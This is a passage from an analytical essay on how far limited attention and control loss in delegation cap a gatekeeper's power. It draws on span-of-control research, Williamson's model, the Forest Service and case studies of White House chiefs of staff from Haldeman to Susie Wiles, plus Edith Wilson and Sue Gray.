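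Gulick was partly right. Districts with a greater mix of occupations had narrower spans at both levels. Higher teacher turnover went with slightly narrower spans in the schools, about 0.3 fewer teachers per administrator for every ten percentage points of annual turnover, but made no detectable difference in the central office. Contrary to the simple version of Gulick's view, districts with a wider variety of teaching programmes had more teachers per administrator. Meier and Bohte suggest that specialised teachers handle the variety themselves and need less supervision. The factors they measured accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in spans in the schools and 25 per cent in the central office.

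Meier and Bohte also asked whether spans affect results. Woodward had found that the successful firms in each branch of industry had similar spans, which suggests that an organisation should stay near the average for its type. But in Texas, school districts whose spans were further from the predictions of Meier and Bohte's model had slightly higher test scores. Wider spans also went with higher scores after the researchers allowed for students' poverty and ethnicity, class sizes, teachers' pay and experience, and spending on teaching.

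Each additional teacher per administrator was associated with a district average score 0.11 points higher. A district one standard deviation above the mean, with about 17 teachers per administrator, would score about 0.36 points higher than an average one. The corresponding difference for the central office is 0.40 points. Both differences are small, since the model's predictions were typically off by about seven points. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a district that runs smoothly may need fewer administrators. The study is good evidence against the view that narrow spans are generally better, at least in schools, but only weak evidence that widening a span would improve anything.

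Large companies were meanwhile becoming flatter. Rajan and Wulf's *The Flattening Firm* (2006) used job descriptions, reporting lines and pay records from more than 300 large US firms. It found that more managers came to report directly to the chief executive, and fewer levels separated the chief executive from division heads. NBER's *The Flattening of Corporate Management*, a summary of an earlier version, reports that chief executives had an average of four direct subordinates in 1986 and seven at the end of the study. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Flattening Corporation*, the data ran to 1999 and came from a consulting firm's confidential pay surveys.

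Graicunas counted 44 possible relationships for a chief executive with four subordinates and 490 for one with seven. If that count measured workload, supervision would have become eleven times as demanding in thirteen years. Much more likely, most of the new relationships took no time, or chief executives supervised each person less closely. Rajan and Wulf's data cover who reported to whom, so they cannot show which happened.

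The most recent figures come from the polling company Gallup. According to Harter's *Span of Control*, the average number of people reporting to a US manager rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, and has grown by nearly half since 2013. But the median stayed at five or six, so the typical manager still has roughly as many subordinates as Hamilton recommended. About two-thirds of managers have fewer than ten subordinates, while 13 per cent have 25 or more. Growth in these very large teams explains most of the latest rise in the average.

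Gallup also found that 97 per cent of managers do some work of their own besides managing, and that it takes up a median of 40 per cent of their time. Nearly half of those who spend more than 40 per cent of their time on such work manage fewer than five people. Among these managers, engagement (Gallup's measure of how committed people are to their work) falls as the team grows. Team size matters less for employees who have useful conversations with their boss. In seven studies with about 44,000 responses, around seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged, whatever the size of their team, compared with one in four of the rest. However, the same people answered both questions, and someone who enjoys a job may well rate the boss's feedback more generously. Gallup also sells tools for choosing and training managers, so it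 has an interest in the conclusion that a manager's talent matters more than team size.

Reviews of the research have found no single number of subordinates that suits every manager. The Zimbabwe Independent's *What is the optimum number of subordinates for a manager* reports that the Center for Evidence-Based Management, which collects research for managers, reached this conclusion in 2021 after a comprehensive review of scientific studies. The ideas it rejected included a "rule of 10" that supposedly goes back to ancient Egypt. IZA World of Labor's *Can firms oversee more workers with fewer managers?*, an economist's overview, likewise concludes that firms' structures differ too much for one rule to fit them all.

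The evidence is also thin for such an old subject. Zoller and Muldoon (2020), in *Journey of a concept*, trace a decline in research since the 1970s. So many factors affect a span that scholars found it hard to isolate any of them, and the topic seemed too practical to interest theorists. The absence of a universal number is therefore partly evidence that none exists and partly a result of how few people have looked for one with good data.

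### From supervising people to filtering papers

These studies are about people who supervise subordinates, while a gatekeeper mainly filters information for a superior, so they apply most directly when a gatekeeper hires readers. In the invented office from the discussion of reading time, 1,000 items arrive each day and one person can read 120 of them in six hours. Eight readers would get through 960. If each reader needed twenty minutes of the gatekeeper's day, the gatekeeper would have three hours and twenty minutes left, enough to read 66 items. The office would then read everything, but the gatekeeper would personally read under 7 per cent of the items instead of 12.

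Graicunas would have objected to eight direct subordinates and put two supervisors between the gatekeeper and the readers. The median company president in 1951 had about eight direct subordinates and no such layer. Which arrangement works better depends mainly on whether the readers' work interlocks, and this finding is the one that applies best to gatekeepers. Volunteers who sort letters from the public rarely need to consult one another, so one person can oversee a great many of them. Work on decision memos does interlock in Urwick's sense, as it did for the two White House deputies who could not split the incoming mail between them. A gatekeeper can therefore delegate the reading of most items much more easily than the reading of the few that matter most.

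The Gallup findings about managers with work of their own probably apply to gatekeepers too. As George W. Bush's staff secretary, Raul Yanes spent about 40 per cent of his time on speeches, close to the median share that US managers spend on their own work. To have a large staff of readers, he would have had to give up some of the speeches or supervise the readers less. The Sears transfers suggest that another person in his post might have chosen differently, so the way a few staff secretaries ran their offices is not good evidence of a general limit.

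Span-of-control figures for managing people do not apply to reading documents. Subordinates need instructions and encouragement and may fall out with colleagues, but they can also work for a week without help. A memo only needs someone to read it, so Hamilton's three to six people cannot be converted into a number of papers. Applying Graicunas's method to the papers would not help either. A thousand documents form 499,500 pairs, and any pair might contain a warning that neither document contains alone. But in nearly all pairs, the two documents have nothing to do with each other, and a gatekeeper cannot use the count to decide which pairs to compare.

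The research is also a poor guide to power because it mostly measures how well organisations perform. Wider spans may go with slightly better test scores because administrators who supervise more teachers interfere less. That would be good for the students, but an administrator who wanted every classroom run in a particular way would see it as a loss of control. Similarly, a chief of staff might run an efficient office of a dozen readers but be unable to make all twelve slant their summaries the same way. Evidence against a fixed limit on supervision therefore doesn't show that a gatekeeper's influence can extend just as far.

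The principal's own span of control also affects the gatekeeper. Facts can get past the gatekeeper through anyone else who reports directly to the principal, so it is harder to keep a fact from a chief executive with seven direct subordinates than from one with four. But the principal will have less time for each of the seven, so each may gain more real authority over his or her own area.

Graicunas noticed that people want to report to the highest boss they can, because direct access helps their careers and shows their status. He added that bosses with too many subordinates tend to take any attempt to reduce the number as an attack on their competence. A chief of staff who tries to shorten the list of people with direct access may therefore meet resistance from both the people on it and the principal.

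## What a gatekeeper loses by delegating

The attention limit caps a gatekeeper's power only if delegation causes control loss, meaning that deputies don't do exactly what the gatekeeper would have done. Without that loss, the limit would hardly matter, since research on span of control has found no fixed ceiling on how many deputies one person can supervise. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that control loss is the basic reason companies do not grow indefinitely.

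### How an instruction wears away

In Williamson's model, a subordinate's work fulfils a fraction a, between 0 and 1, of what the superior intended. For simplicity, he assumes that a is the same at every level. He also assumes that nobody further down makes up the loss, so aᵏ of the original intention is left after k handovers. If a is 0.9, that is 90 per cent after one handover, 81 per cent after two and about 73 per cent after three.

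Suppose every manager in a company supervises ten people, and ten workers under one manager do as much of what the manager wants as nine perfectly obedient workers would. With a second layer of managers, 100 workers do the work of 81, and with a third, 1,000 do the work of 729. Each new layer multiplies useful output by nine but multiplies the wage bill by more than ten, because the company needs ten copies of the old hierarchy and someone to run them all. Eventually another layer costs more than it earns.

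The calculation is different for a gatekeeper in government, because taxpayers pay the deputies and the gatekeeper wants influence rather than profit. If a is 0.9, ten deputies still add nine deputies' worth of shaping. So the control loss that stops a company from growing need not stop a gatekeeper from hiring. Williamson's result is therefore not enough to establish premise 4, that limited attention substantially caps a gatekeeper's power. The premise also requires the loss at each handover to be large.

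Williamson took his main evidence that the loss can be large from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed stories and drawings along a chain. One drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat by the time eighteen people had copied it in turn. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, and some opinions turned into their opposites. These experiments probably exaggerate what happens in an office, where a deputy can reread a written instruction and there are far fewer than eighteen handovers. But Bartlett also noticed that people were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important, so a deputy may change a message without realising that he should warn anyone.

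Williamson thought some loss would occur even if everyone wanted the same thing. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, gave more weight to the possibility that people's goals differ. He expected officials to interpret orders to suit themselves, their offices or their favourite policies, and he classified them by motive. Suppose a chief of staff tells the deputies to play down objections to a tax cut. A "climber", who wants promotion, might overdo it to please the chief. A "conserver", who wants security, might make only changes that nobody would notice. A "zealot" for balanced budgets might leave every objection in, and a "statesman", who is loyal to the whole country, might refuse.

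A zealot deputy who slants more papers against the chief than for him does more harm than leaving the whole pile unread. Even if he follows the chief's wishes on 60 per cent of papers, slants 30 per cent the opposite way and leaves the rest alone, the chief's net gain is roughly 30 per cent rather than 60. Downs offered all this as a list of hypotheses, without data, and left the full argument to his book *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967).

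Gordon Tullock, who spent nine years in the US Foreign Service before he wrote about bureaucracy, called the same process "whispering down the lane". According to Econlib's guide to his work, he thought errors would multiply with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. Complexity matters a great deal to a gatekeeper. A simple instruction such as "Send me anything about Iran" will probably get through several handovers intact, but a subtle one such as "Make the cautious option look a little weaker, but not so that anyone notices" may be distorted at the first.

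Tullock also noticed a pressure that counteracts this loss of control. An official's performance is hard to measure, so officials get ahead partly by doing what their supervisors want. Ambitious deputies may therefore work out a chief's preferences and act on them without needing instructions that could be garbled on the way down.

### What survives in a pile of 1,000

Suppose 1,000 items arrive each day. The chief handles 100 and passes the other 900 to deputies. If each layer of deputies preserves the chief's intended shaping for a fraction a of the items it receives, that shaping survives for 100 + 900a items with one layer and 100 + 900a² with two.

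| Fraction that survives each handover (a) | Chief alone | One layer of deputies | Two layers of deputies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 96% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 82% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 55% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 28% | 14% |

The cap depends almost entirely on how faithful the deputies are, but even poor deputies help. If there are two layers and half the chief's intention is lost at each layer, he still shapes more than three times as many items as he could alone. These values of a are invented, and nobody seems to have measured a for a gatekeeper's staff.

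The chief can also choose which 100 items to keep. If those include 16 of the day's 20 important papers, only four go to the deputies. With a = 0.5 and one layer, the chief's shaping would survive in 18 of the 20, or 90 per cent by weight, compared with 55 per cent by number.

Control loss is far more serious when the chief wants to suppress a fact, because the fact has to be stopped on every route. Suppose ten papers mention it. The chief stops one, and nine deputies handle one each, stopping it with probability 0.8. The chance that none of the ten reaches the principal is only about 13 per cent (0.8⁹), although the same deputies preserve 82 per cent of the chief's shaping on an ordinary day. Even a 76 per cent chance of suppressing the fact would require each deputy to stop it 97 per cent of the time.

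A chief who wanted more faithful deputies could check their work. Tullock recommended doing this at random and without warning. In a formal model, Calvo and colleagues found that control loss does not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them. The intuition is that someone who might be watched at any moment has to work properly all the time.

Random checks need not take long. If nine deputies each summarise 100 items a day, and the chief compares three of each deputy's summaries, chosen at random, with the originals, the daily checks take two and a quarter hours at five minutes a comparison. A deputy who departs from instructions on 20 items a day has about a 49 per cent chance of being caught on any day and a 97 per cent chance over a working week. But checks only help if the chief's instructions were clear enough to check against and the chief can do something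 about a deputy who ignored them.

### Deputies in the White House

Chiefs of staff can't always do much about such a deputy. Cohen and Walcott quote Marlin Fitzwater, the former press secretary, who said business executives struggle in the job because they are used to giving orders and controlling pay, whereas in the White House "oftentimes you can't fire people." When Samuel Skinner became the elder Bush's chief of staff, the president told him he did not want wholesale changes. Skinner's deputy, Henson Moore, thought the two of them had little power to get things done once the staff knew they could not touch anyone.

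Skinner also worried that staff who owe their jobs to the president have no particular duty to the chief, and can go around him unless the president refuses to let them. Bush had chosen Andrew Card as deputy to Skinner's predecessor, John Sununu. A few years later Leon Panetta, Bill Clinton's second chief of staff, tried to replace the press secretary, Dee Dee Myers. She appealed to Clinton in person, and he kept her on for several months with a grander title. Howard Baker avoided the problem under Reagan by replacing nearly everyone when he arrived. His aide John Tuck said this let one person control the paper and people that reached the president.

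Chiefs delegate anyway because they have little choice. Cohen and Walcott conclude that the job demands more than one person can do, and that chiefs divide it according to their own interests and experience. Skinner disliked travelling, so Moore accompanied the president on trips. Moore said that whoever travels with the president becomes the chief of staff for the time being. By delegating the travel, Skinner also gave up hours with the president.

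Howard Baker thought that chiefs of staff now have so much responsibility and paper that, like the president, they need someone to watch out for them. If he was right, a chief's deputies are the chief's own gatekeepers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the chief is an adviser to the president but a principal to the deputies, so some of the real authority that the chief takes from the president passes to the deputies. Donald Regan, Reagan's second chief of staff, relied on four subordinates, known to other officials as "the Mice", whose influence far exceeded their rank.

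The Office of the Chief of Staff has grown unevenly. By Cohen and Walcott's count, it had 7 staff under James Baker in 1992 and 20 under John Podesta in 1998. It averaged about 10 under George W. Bush, rose to 17 under Barack Obama and reached 24 in 2019.

Not all of this growth increased the chief's reading capacity. The figures for 1998, the Obama years and 2019 include senior advisers and their assistants, whom other administrations placed elsewhere. Panetta had begun to put such people in his office, assuming they would then report to the president through him. This was a sensible way to discourage advisers from bypassing him, but an adviser who reports to the chief does not necessarily read anything for the chief. Cohen and Walcott add that the office grew after 1996 partly because its larger staff needed coordinating. This fits Downs's "law" that any attempt to control one complex organisation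 tends to create another.

### Why the forest rangers did not drift apart

Handovers don't always lose a lot. The US Forest Service of the 1950s remained strongly unified, according to Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, even though its rangers ran districts scattered across the country and worked far from their superiors. Regional foresters and forest supervisors stood between the rangers and the chief in Washington, which made three handovers. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied five rangers in different parts of the country to find out why the service stayed so unified, and published the results as *The Forest Ranger* in 1960.

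Part of Kaufman's answer was that superiors had made many of the rangers' decisions in advance. He called these decisions "preformed". Headquarters worked out what kinds of situations were likely to arise and set out what to do in each. A ranger then only had to decide which category a case belonged to and follow the steps.

The service also had several ways to catch a ranger who departed from them. Rangers wrote reports and kept official diaries, inspectors visited, and members of the public could appeal against a ranger's decision. Appeals took very little of headquarters' attention, because people with a grievance looked for departures themselves.

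Kaufman gave at least as much weight to selection and training. A willing ranger who lacks the skill will carry out a decision badly, and a skilled one who hates the decision may do just as much damage. The service looked for willing and able people, trained them after they joined, and encouraged them to identify with it. Much of the resulting conformity was voluntary. Downs later argued that organisations prefer selective recruitment to indoctrination, because changing what people deeply care about is risky and expensive.

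Kaufman's account is a strong counterexample to the view that a gatekeeper must lose much by delegating. For nine-tenths of an intention to survive three handovers, each handover has to preserve about 97 per cent of what reaches it. Kaufman did not measure this, and he studied only five rangers, but what he described looks much closer to 97 per cent than to 50 per cent.

A chief of staff would find it hard to copy the Forest Service, which could shape people over whole careers, because chiefs of staff last two years on average. Grazing permits and timber sales also recur in much the same form, so Forest Service headquarters could foresee most of what a ranger would meet. A chief could write similar rules for routine mail, but it is much harder to write one for a cable that matters only because of something that happened the day before.

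The rangers' unity also had drawbacks. David Iverson, a Forest Service economist for 29 years, treats Kaufman's book as a record of how the agency cut itself off from the society around it in *Kaufman's Paradox* (2017). *Kaufman, Herbert Forest Ranger 30 Years Later* (Tipple and Wellman, 1991) describes how environmental laws and greater public involvement then opened up a relatively closed system. The Forest History Society (2018) reports that the laws required the agency to add scientists from outside forestry to its planning teams, and it traces some of the agency's later difficulties to the make-up of its staff.

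If a gatekeeper hires only like-minded deputies, they may carry out instructions faithfully but overlook the same things the gatekeeper does, including warnings that someone with a different background would have recognised.

### Deputies who have to know

The rangers carried out policies that the Forest Service was happy to defend in public. But deputies who know that a gatekeeper plans to mislead the principal can refuse to take part or tell someone.

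Suppose a chief's plan needs ten deputies, and each independently refuses with probability 0.05. The chance that all ten comply is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so even with staff this reliable he has a two-in-five chance of at least one refusal. With twenty deputies, the chance that all comply falls to about 36 per cent. If he tries three ten-deputy plans, and each deputy decides afresh each time, the chance that nobody ever refuses is about 21 per cent.

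Real deputies are unlikely to decide independently. The same chief may have picked them all for loyalty, and each may wait to see what the others do. In the extreme case they all comply or all refuse, and the chance of full compliance is 95 per cent rather than 60. Copies of a single AI system used as deputies might come close to this extreme. Downs thought senior officials value personal loyalty in their immediate subordinates because all senior officials have to do things that would be very embarrassing if made public. Jean Tirole, who later built the model of real authority with Philippe Aghion, argued in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) that coalitions within a hierarchy can greatly reduce both supervision and communication. A chief and deputies who protect one another could keep a good deal from a president, although deputies can also form a coalition against the chief.

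A deputy who has doubts about helping the gatekeeper block a paper may refuse without exposing the plan. He may write an honest summary and keep quiet, which lets that one paper through, but the principal still does not know that anyone tried to stop it. The deputy is more likely to speak up if he has his own access to the principal, as many White House deputies do.

The chief can also hide the purpose of an instruction. If he wants to keep a department's long-range warnings from the president, he could tell the deputies to hold back any paper that does not bear on a decision due this month. The instruction sounds reasonable, much like the rule that the elder Bush's staff secretary followed during the Gulf War, and the deputies don't have to know its purpose. In Kaufman's terms, it is a preformed decision. But it also holds back long-range papers that the chief would like the president to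 see, and the department can get around it by attaching its warning to something urgent.

The chief can instead handle the sensitive papers alone, so that no deputy needs to know about them. This is easy with five papers a day, but fifty would take more than eight hours if each needed ten minutes to rewrite convincingly. The attention limit is therefore tightest when gatekeepers shape papers in ways they could not admit to, because anyone who helps could become a witness.

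## Chiefs of staff and the information that got past them

According to premise 4, enough information escapes a gatekeeper to substantially cap the gatekeeper's power. Several White House chiefs of staff have tried to stop this, and journalists and scholars have recorded some of what got past them. But these cases support the premise only if the information got through because the chief of staff ran out of time. If a president telephones a friend every night because he likes the friend's advice, a chief of staff who could read memos faster would have no more control over the call.

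To test whether information got past a gatekeeper because the gatekeeper lacked time, we can imagine the same gatekeeper with the same authority but unlimited time. If the information would still have reached the principal, it got through for some other reason.

### Haldeman and Regan

H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon's first chief of staff, had authority over the rest of the White House staff and controlled who saw the president. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How White House Chiefs of Staff Help Govern*, he particularly wanted to prevent end runs, which he told his staff were the main occupation of "98 percent of the people in the bureaucracy". He ordered them not to let anyone get around him or them, and warned that any staff member who tried an end run would be missed at the White House.

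The 98 per cent figure was surely a guess, but the rule was an easy way to save attention. Haldeman did not have to watch every route to the president himself, because he had told every aide to watch too.

Some people still reached Nixon without going through Haldeman. Charles Colson, a political aide, dealt with the president directly because Nixon wanted him to, and Haldeman would not have changed that by working longer days.

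Nixon also seems to have wanted most other people kept out. An insider quoted by Cohen and Walcott said that Haldeman "was implementing Nixon's instructions faithfully, maybe harshly", and that Nixon was a recluse who disliked listening to people plead for special causes. Chris Whipple, who wrote a history of the chiefs of staff, told Smithsonian Magazine that Nixon wanted a powerful chief who would give him time and space to think. Nixon also distrusted career officials, whom he thought biased against his conservative goals. According to Brookings' *Cabinet secretaries versus the White House staff*, this is partly why he expanded the White House staff and ran his main foreign policies from the White House, including the Vietnam peace talks and the opening to China.

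If the insider was right, Haldeman had high coverage but less power than his reputation suggested, because a gatekeeper who turns away exactly the people the president would have changes very little. Many people believed he tried to control policy, which he denied.

A president who sees few people has trouble checking whether his chief of staff is turning away the right ones. Nixon could want fewer visitors without knowing what any particular visitor would have told him. Haldeman later wrote that he had ignored some of Nixon's angrier orders because he thought Nixon would regret them. So he had some authority of his own, even if he used it in what he took to be Nixon's interest.

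Cohen and Walcott contrast Donald Regan, Ronald Reagan's second chief of staff, with Haldeman and write that Regan "overly protected" the president, whose friends had to go public to reach him. This is evidence that Regan's control worked fairly well, because friends have reason to avoid criticising the White House in public, where everyone else hears their advice and it may embarrass the president.

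Still, Reagan's friends could get around Regan by talking to reporters, and he could not have stopped them even with unlimited time. A free press limits a gatekeeper's power whether or not the gatekeeper is overworked. Going to the press works best for a few serious complaints from people whom reporters want to quote, and hardly at all for an official with a technical objection to a memo.

Regan also missed a secret operation inside the White House, in which national security staff used profits from arms sales to Iran to support the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, later testified that he had deliberately not told Reagan about the diversion, and Regan said he had not known either. The Tower Commission, which Reagan appointed to investigate, criticised Regan for not insisting on an orderly process.

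More time might have helped Regan, since he could have asked more questions about what the national security staff were doing. But Poindexter was hiding the diversion, so a busy schedule is at most part of the explanation. Poindexter was acting as a gatekeeper himself, so neither Regan nor the president learned of the diversion. Premise 4 treats the information that one gatekeeper misses as a limit on gatekeepers' power, but in this case it gave power to another gatekeeper.

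### Kelly's rules and Harp's printouts

Donald Trump's first White House began with very little control over access. According to Cohen and Walcott, more than a dozen staff members, some of them below the top rank, could see Trump in the Oval Office without asking or even telling the chief of staff. John Kelly, who became chief of staff in July 2017, introduced the August 2017 clearance procedure for paper and also tried to regulate visitors.

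Cohen and Walcott attribute Kelly's failure to Trump's resistance to the new system. Kelly left after sixteen months. Trump was also known for calling friends and supporters from his private quarters to ask for political opinions. Even a chief of staff with unlimited time and attention would have needed Trump's permission to listen to these calls, let alone stop them.

Limited attention could have contributed indirectly, by adding to the president's resistance. If two busy officials have to clear every document, papers take longer to arrive, and an impatient president has a reason to get his information elsewhere. But Trump's habits were older than Kelly's procedure. Aides were walking into the Oval Office months before Kelly arrived, and Cohen and Walcott trace Trump's management style to his years in real estate and reality television.

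In Trump's second term, his executive assistant, Natalie Harp, gives him some of the news articles he reads. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump gave $45,000 cash gifts to Natalie Harp, two other close aides*, she is known in the White House as the "human printer" because she carries a portable printer to give him articles and social media posts on paper, which he prefers. CP24's *‘My Guardian and Protector’*, a CNN report from August 2026, describes Harp as sitting inside the Oval Office, whereas Trump's first-term personal secretary sat outside it. The report adds that she attends meetings, types his posts and passes on messages from allies, and that foreign leaders have tried to reach him through her.

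Harp decides which articles to print, so she is also a gatekeeper, although she mainly gets information to the president rather than keeping it from him. This takes much less attention, because an aide who wants him to see one article only has to find it, whereas nobody could read everything published about a president in a day.

Susie Wiles was chief of staff for most of this period, and her job included overseeing what reached the president. She had also co-managed the 2024 campaign with Chris LaCivita, and neither of them directly oversaw Harp during it, according to The Bulwark's *Meet Trump’s ‘Human Printer’*. A lack of time does not easily explain this. If Harp printed forty articles a day, a deputy spending a minute on each could check them all in forty minutes.

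The evidence that Trump wanted the printouts is much stronger. A source told The Bulwark that Trump needs someone to bring him a constant supply of information, and said of Harp, "If she wasn't doing this, someone else would." Several people told CNN that Harp's methods had annoyed senior aides, who at times tried to remove her from the inner circle. A White House spokesman called her one of the president's most loyal and hardest-working aides. IBTimes UK's *Trump Moves Natalie Harp Into His Private White House Hideaway* summarises a New York Times report that in October 2026 Trump moved her into the private dining room where he watches television, makes calls and does business. It was unclear whether the move was permanent.

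An episode in the autumn of 2026 fits the attention explanation better. Trump banned CNN, MS NOW and Politico reporters from the White House hours after Harp showed him a compilation of critical coverage from MS NOW, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The New Republic's *What Natalie Harp Showed Trump Before He Banned CNN from White House*. He was already angry about his coverage and had raised the idea of a ban several times before, but aides had talked him out of it by suggesting less conspicuous ways to restrict reporters.

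The Daily Beast's *White House Staff Blame Media Ban on President Being Left Unsupervised* summarises a Politico report that this time Trump decided to act while Wiles was out of town, and that many of his staff learned of the ban from his public announcement. If that is right, one person's inability to be everywhere did matter, because Wiles could have argued against the ban again if she had been at the White House, whereas reading faster would not have helped her.

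These accounts warrant caution because they rely on unnamed sources, and two of the outlets that reported on the decision, CNN and Politico, were among those Trump had banned. A White House official told the Journal that senior staff were with Trump when he announced the ban, so he had advisers around him. Trump himself said he was reacting to "cumulative stories over the last two years", according to Hindustan Times' *Is Natalie Harp behind Trump's White House media ban?* If so, the compilation may have affected the timing of the ban more than the decision to impose it. He also watches a lot of television and could have seen the same coverage without Harp.

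### Two gatekeepers who may have had too much to do

Edith Wilson is a more obvious example of a gatekeeper who may have been overloaded. In October 1919 her husband, President Woodrow Wilson, had a stroke that left him partly paralysed and able to do very little work for months. She and his doctor kept nearly all visitors away. In a memoir published about twenty years later, she wrote that she studied every paper that came from department heads and senators and shortened those that had to go to him. She denied making any decisions about public affairs, but said she made "the very important decision of when to present matters to my husband".

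That decision gave her a good deal of power, because Wilson could learn little without help. Historians still disagree about how much she decided on his behalf.

She was also nursing Wilson, had no experience running a government, and had no large staff to read for her. Officials waited for replies, posts stayed vacant, and some bills became law without his signature because he did not act on them within the ten days the Constitution allows.

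Her workload probably contributed to these delays, but Wilson's illness would have caused most of them anyway. Suppose 30 papers a day needed his attention and he could manage three. A faster reader in her place could have chosen the three more carefully, but the other 27 would still have waited. By her own account, she also held business back on purpose, because a doctor had told her that worry could harm his recovery.

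As under Kelly's procedure, papers needed approval to reach the president, so he did not see those that Edith Wilson chose to withhold or those she had no time for. People who needed decisions sometimes went ahead without him. Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, called cabinet meetings in the absence of the president, who gave this as his reason for forcing Lansing out in February 1920.

Similarly, when Nixon was fighting to stay in office in 1974, his chief of staff, Alexander Haig, assembled a small group to handle the routine business of the White House, according to Cohen and Walcott. Both cases suggest that a gatekeeper's attention matters less when the principal has almost none to give, because the people around the principal make the decisions.

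Sue Gray is a more recent and more disputed example. A former senior civil servant, she became Downing Street chief of staff when Keir Starmer took office as prime minister in July 2024. In the following months, press reports, mostly quoting unnamed people, described her as a bottleneck and claimed that she controlled access to Starmer too tightly and that decisions, including the appointment of political advisers, were waiting for her. Ministers defended her in public, and her supporters said colleagues were blaming her unfairly. She resigned in October 2024, saying that "intense commentary around my position" risked becoming a distraction from the government's work.

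Some of those who criticised her may have been rivals, and the reports appeared during a wider dispute about her pay and influence. A new government also has hundreds of appointments to make at once, so delays are likely whoever is in charge. The public claims and denials do not establish how many papers were waiting for her, how long they waited, or whether she held any back deliberately, all of which would be needed to show that limited attention caused the delays.

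Even if the claims were true, they would be evidence of delayed decisions rather than of information getting past her. Criticism of Gray herself certainly did get out, since her critics, like Reagan's friends, used the press. She could not have prevented this by working faster.

| Gatekeeper | What they controlled | What got past them | Was limited attention the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H. R. Haldeman | Staff and access to Nixon | Aides whom Nixon wanted to see, such as Colson | No |
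| Donald Regan | Staff and access to Reagan | Public appeals from friends; the secret diversion of money, which did not reach Reagan either | No for the appeals; perhaps partly for the diversion |
| John Kelly | Paper and, in principle, visitors | Trump's telephone calls and informal advisers | Mostly no; Trump resisted |
| Susie Wiles | Staff and official paper | Harp's printouts | No for the printouts; her absence may have mattered to the media ban |
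| Edith Wilson | Nearly all paper and visitors | Very little, though officials acted without the president | Partly the cause of delays, but Wilson's illness mattered more |
| Sue Gray | Access to Starmer and some appointments, according to press reports | Criticism through the press | Unclear |

### Flows the president keeps open

In the Nixon and Trump cases, information got past the chief of staff mainly because the president wanted it to. This supports the rival view that a gatekeeper's power depends much more on the principal's wishes than on the gatekeeper's reading time. Cohen and Walcott say a chief of staff can do little if the president wants to keep control of even a minor matter. Whipple likewise thinks a chief can do almost nothing unless the president empowers him.

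A senior official told Cohen and Walcott that Bill Clinton kept undermining the authority of his first chief of staff, Mack McLarty, by letting in people he knew from his campaign. Under his second chief, Leon Panetta, the political adviser Dick Morris changed speeches after the chief's office had cleared them. Panetta threatened to resign unless this stopped, and it did. The campaign's leading figures instead debated their differences at Wednesday night meetings in the president's residence.

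Panetta needed Clinton to make the office's clearance of speeches binding, not more time to read them, since his office had already done that. His threat helped to change what Clinton would allow, so Clinton's chiefs did not simply have to accept a fixed preference. Donald Rumsfeld made a similar bargain under Gerald Ford, agreeing to oversee the White House only if Ford gave him a chief of staff's authority. So a gatekeeper can sometimes close a route that the president has kept open, though mainly by persuading the president to close it.

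A statistical study also supports the view that presidents set their own habits. *Do White House Chiefs of Staff “manage up”?* uses records of presidents' daily work from John F. Kennedy to George W. Bush, covering 48 years, nine presidencies, 21 chiefs of staff and one long period without a chief. It found little evidence that chiefs affected the length, density or composition of the working day, whether by taking tasks away from presidents, making the day more efficient or steering presidents towards particular activities.

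The study is useful because it does not depend on famous quarrels. But a president's diary shows how he spent his time, not what anyone left out of his papers. A half-hour briefing that presents four options looks the same in the diary as one that presents three. The study is therefore better evidence that chiefs don't control presidents' schedules than that they don't shape presidents' information. With only 21 chiefs, it could also miss a moderate effect.

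Explaining a chief's success or failure by the president's wishes can also be too easy, because one can say that the president wanted access controlled if the chief succeeded and resisted if the chief failed. We therefore need evidence of what the president wanted that is independent of the outcome. This evidence is good for Trump, who kept Harp close even though senior aides tried to push her out, and reasonably good for Nixon. It is weak for Reagan, and some of it suggests that he cooperated with his gatekeepers rather than looked for ways around them, since he regularly told his staff when he had met someone without them.

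A direct route to the president may also bring him less information than it appears to. One former chief of staff told Cohen and Walcott about visitors who said they would tell the president his policy was the dumbest thing they had ever seen. Once inside, they told him how wonderful he was, and they left convinced they had been frank with him. Henson Moore, a deputy chief under George H. W. Bush, thought only a few people very close to a president could overcome the aura of the Oval Office.

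When a gatekeeper is hiding bad news from the president, one visitor who states it clearly may do more to limit the gatekeeper's power than ten unsupervised visitors who flatter the president.

### What six cases can show

Kelly's failure shows that a written rule covering all paper and strong support from the chief's own office do not guarantee control. Regan's experience shows that a gatekeeper can limit access and still miss something important. We cannot tell from these six cases how often limited attention lets information through, but they probably make it look rarer than it is.

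People mostly write about quarrels, so the public record underrepresents information that got past a gatekeeper for lack of time. A president who defies his chief of staff makes news, but a memo that reaches him unchanged because the chief had no time to read it usually doesn't, and the chief may never learn that it mattered. Suppose 100 items get past various gatekeepers, 80 because the gatekeeper lacked time and 20 because the president wanted them. If newspapers and memoirs report ten of the 20 but only two of the 80, limited attention will have caused four-fifths of all the cases but only one-sixth of the reported ones. Someone who picked six well-known cases at random from a large record with those proportions would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none caused by limited attention.

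These cases are not a random sample either. Five of the six come from the White House, and two of them concern Trump, who according to Cohen and Walcott has departed further from the usual model than any other modern president. Presidents also choose chiefs of staff who suit them, so it is harder to separate what the chief did from what the president wanted. Trump replaced Wiles with Stephen Miller on 6 November 2026. *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller* (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026) notes that Miller favoured a harder line on immigration and the war with Iran, and that his appointment could signal a change of strategy. If the information that reaches Trump also becomes more hawkish, that could be because Miller shapes it or because Trump wanted a chief who would.

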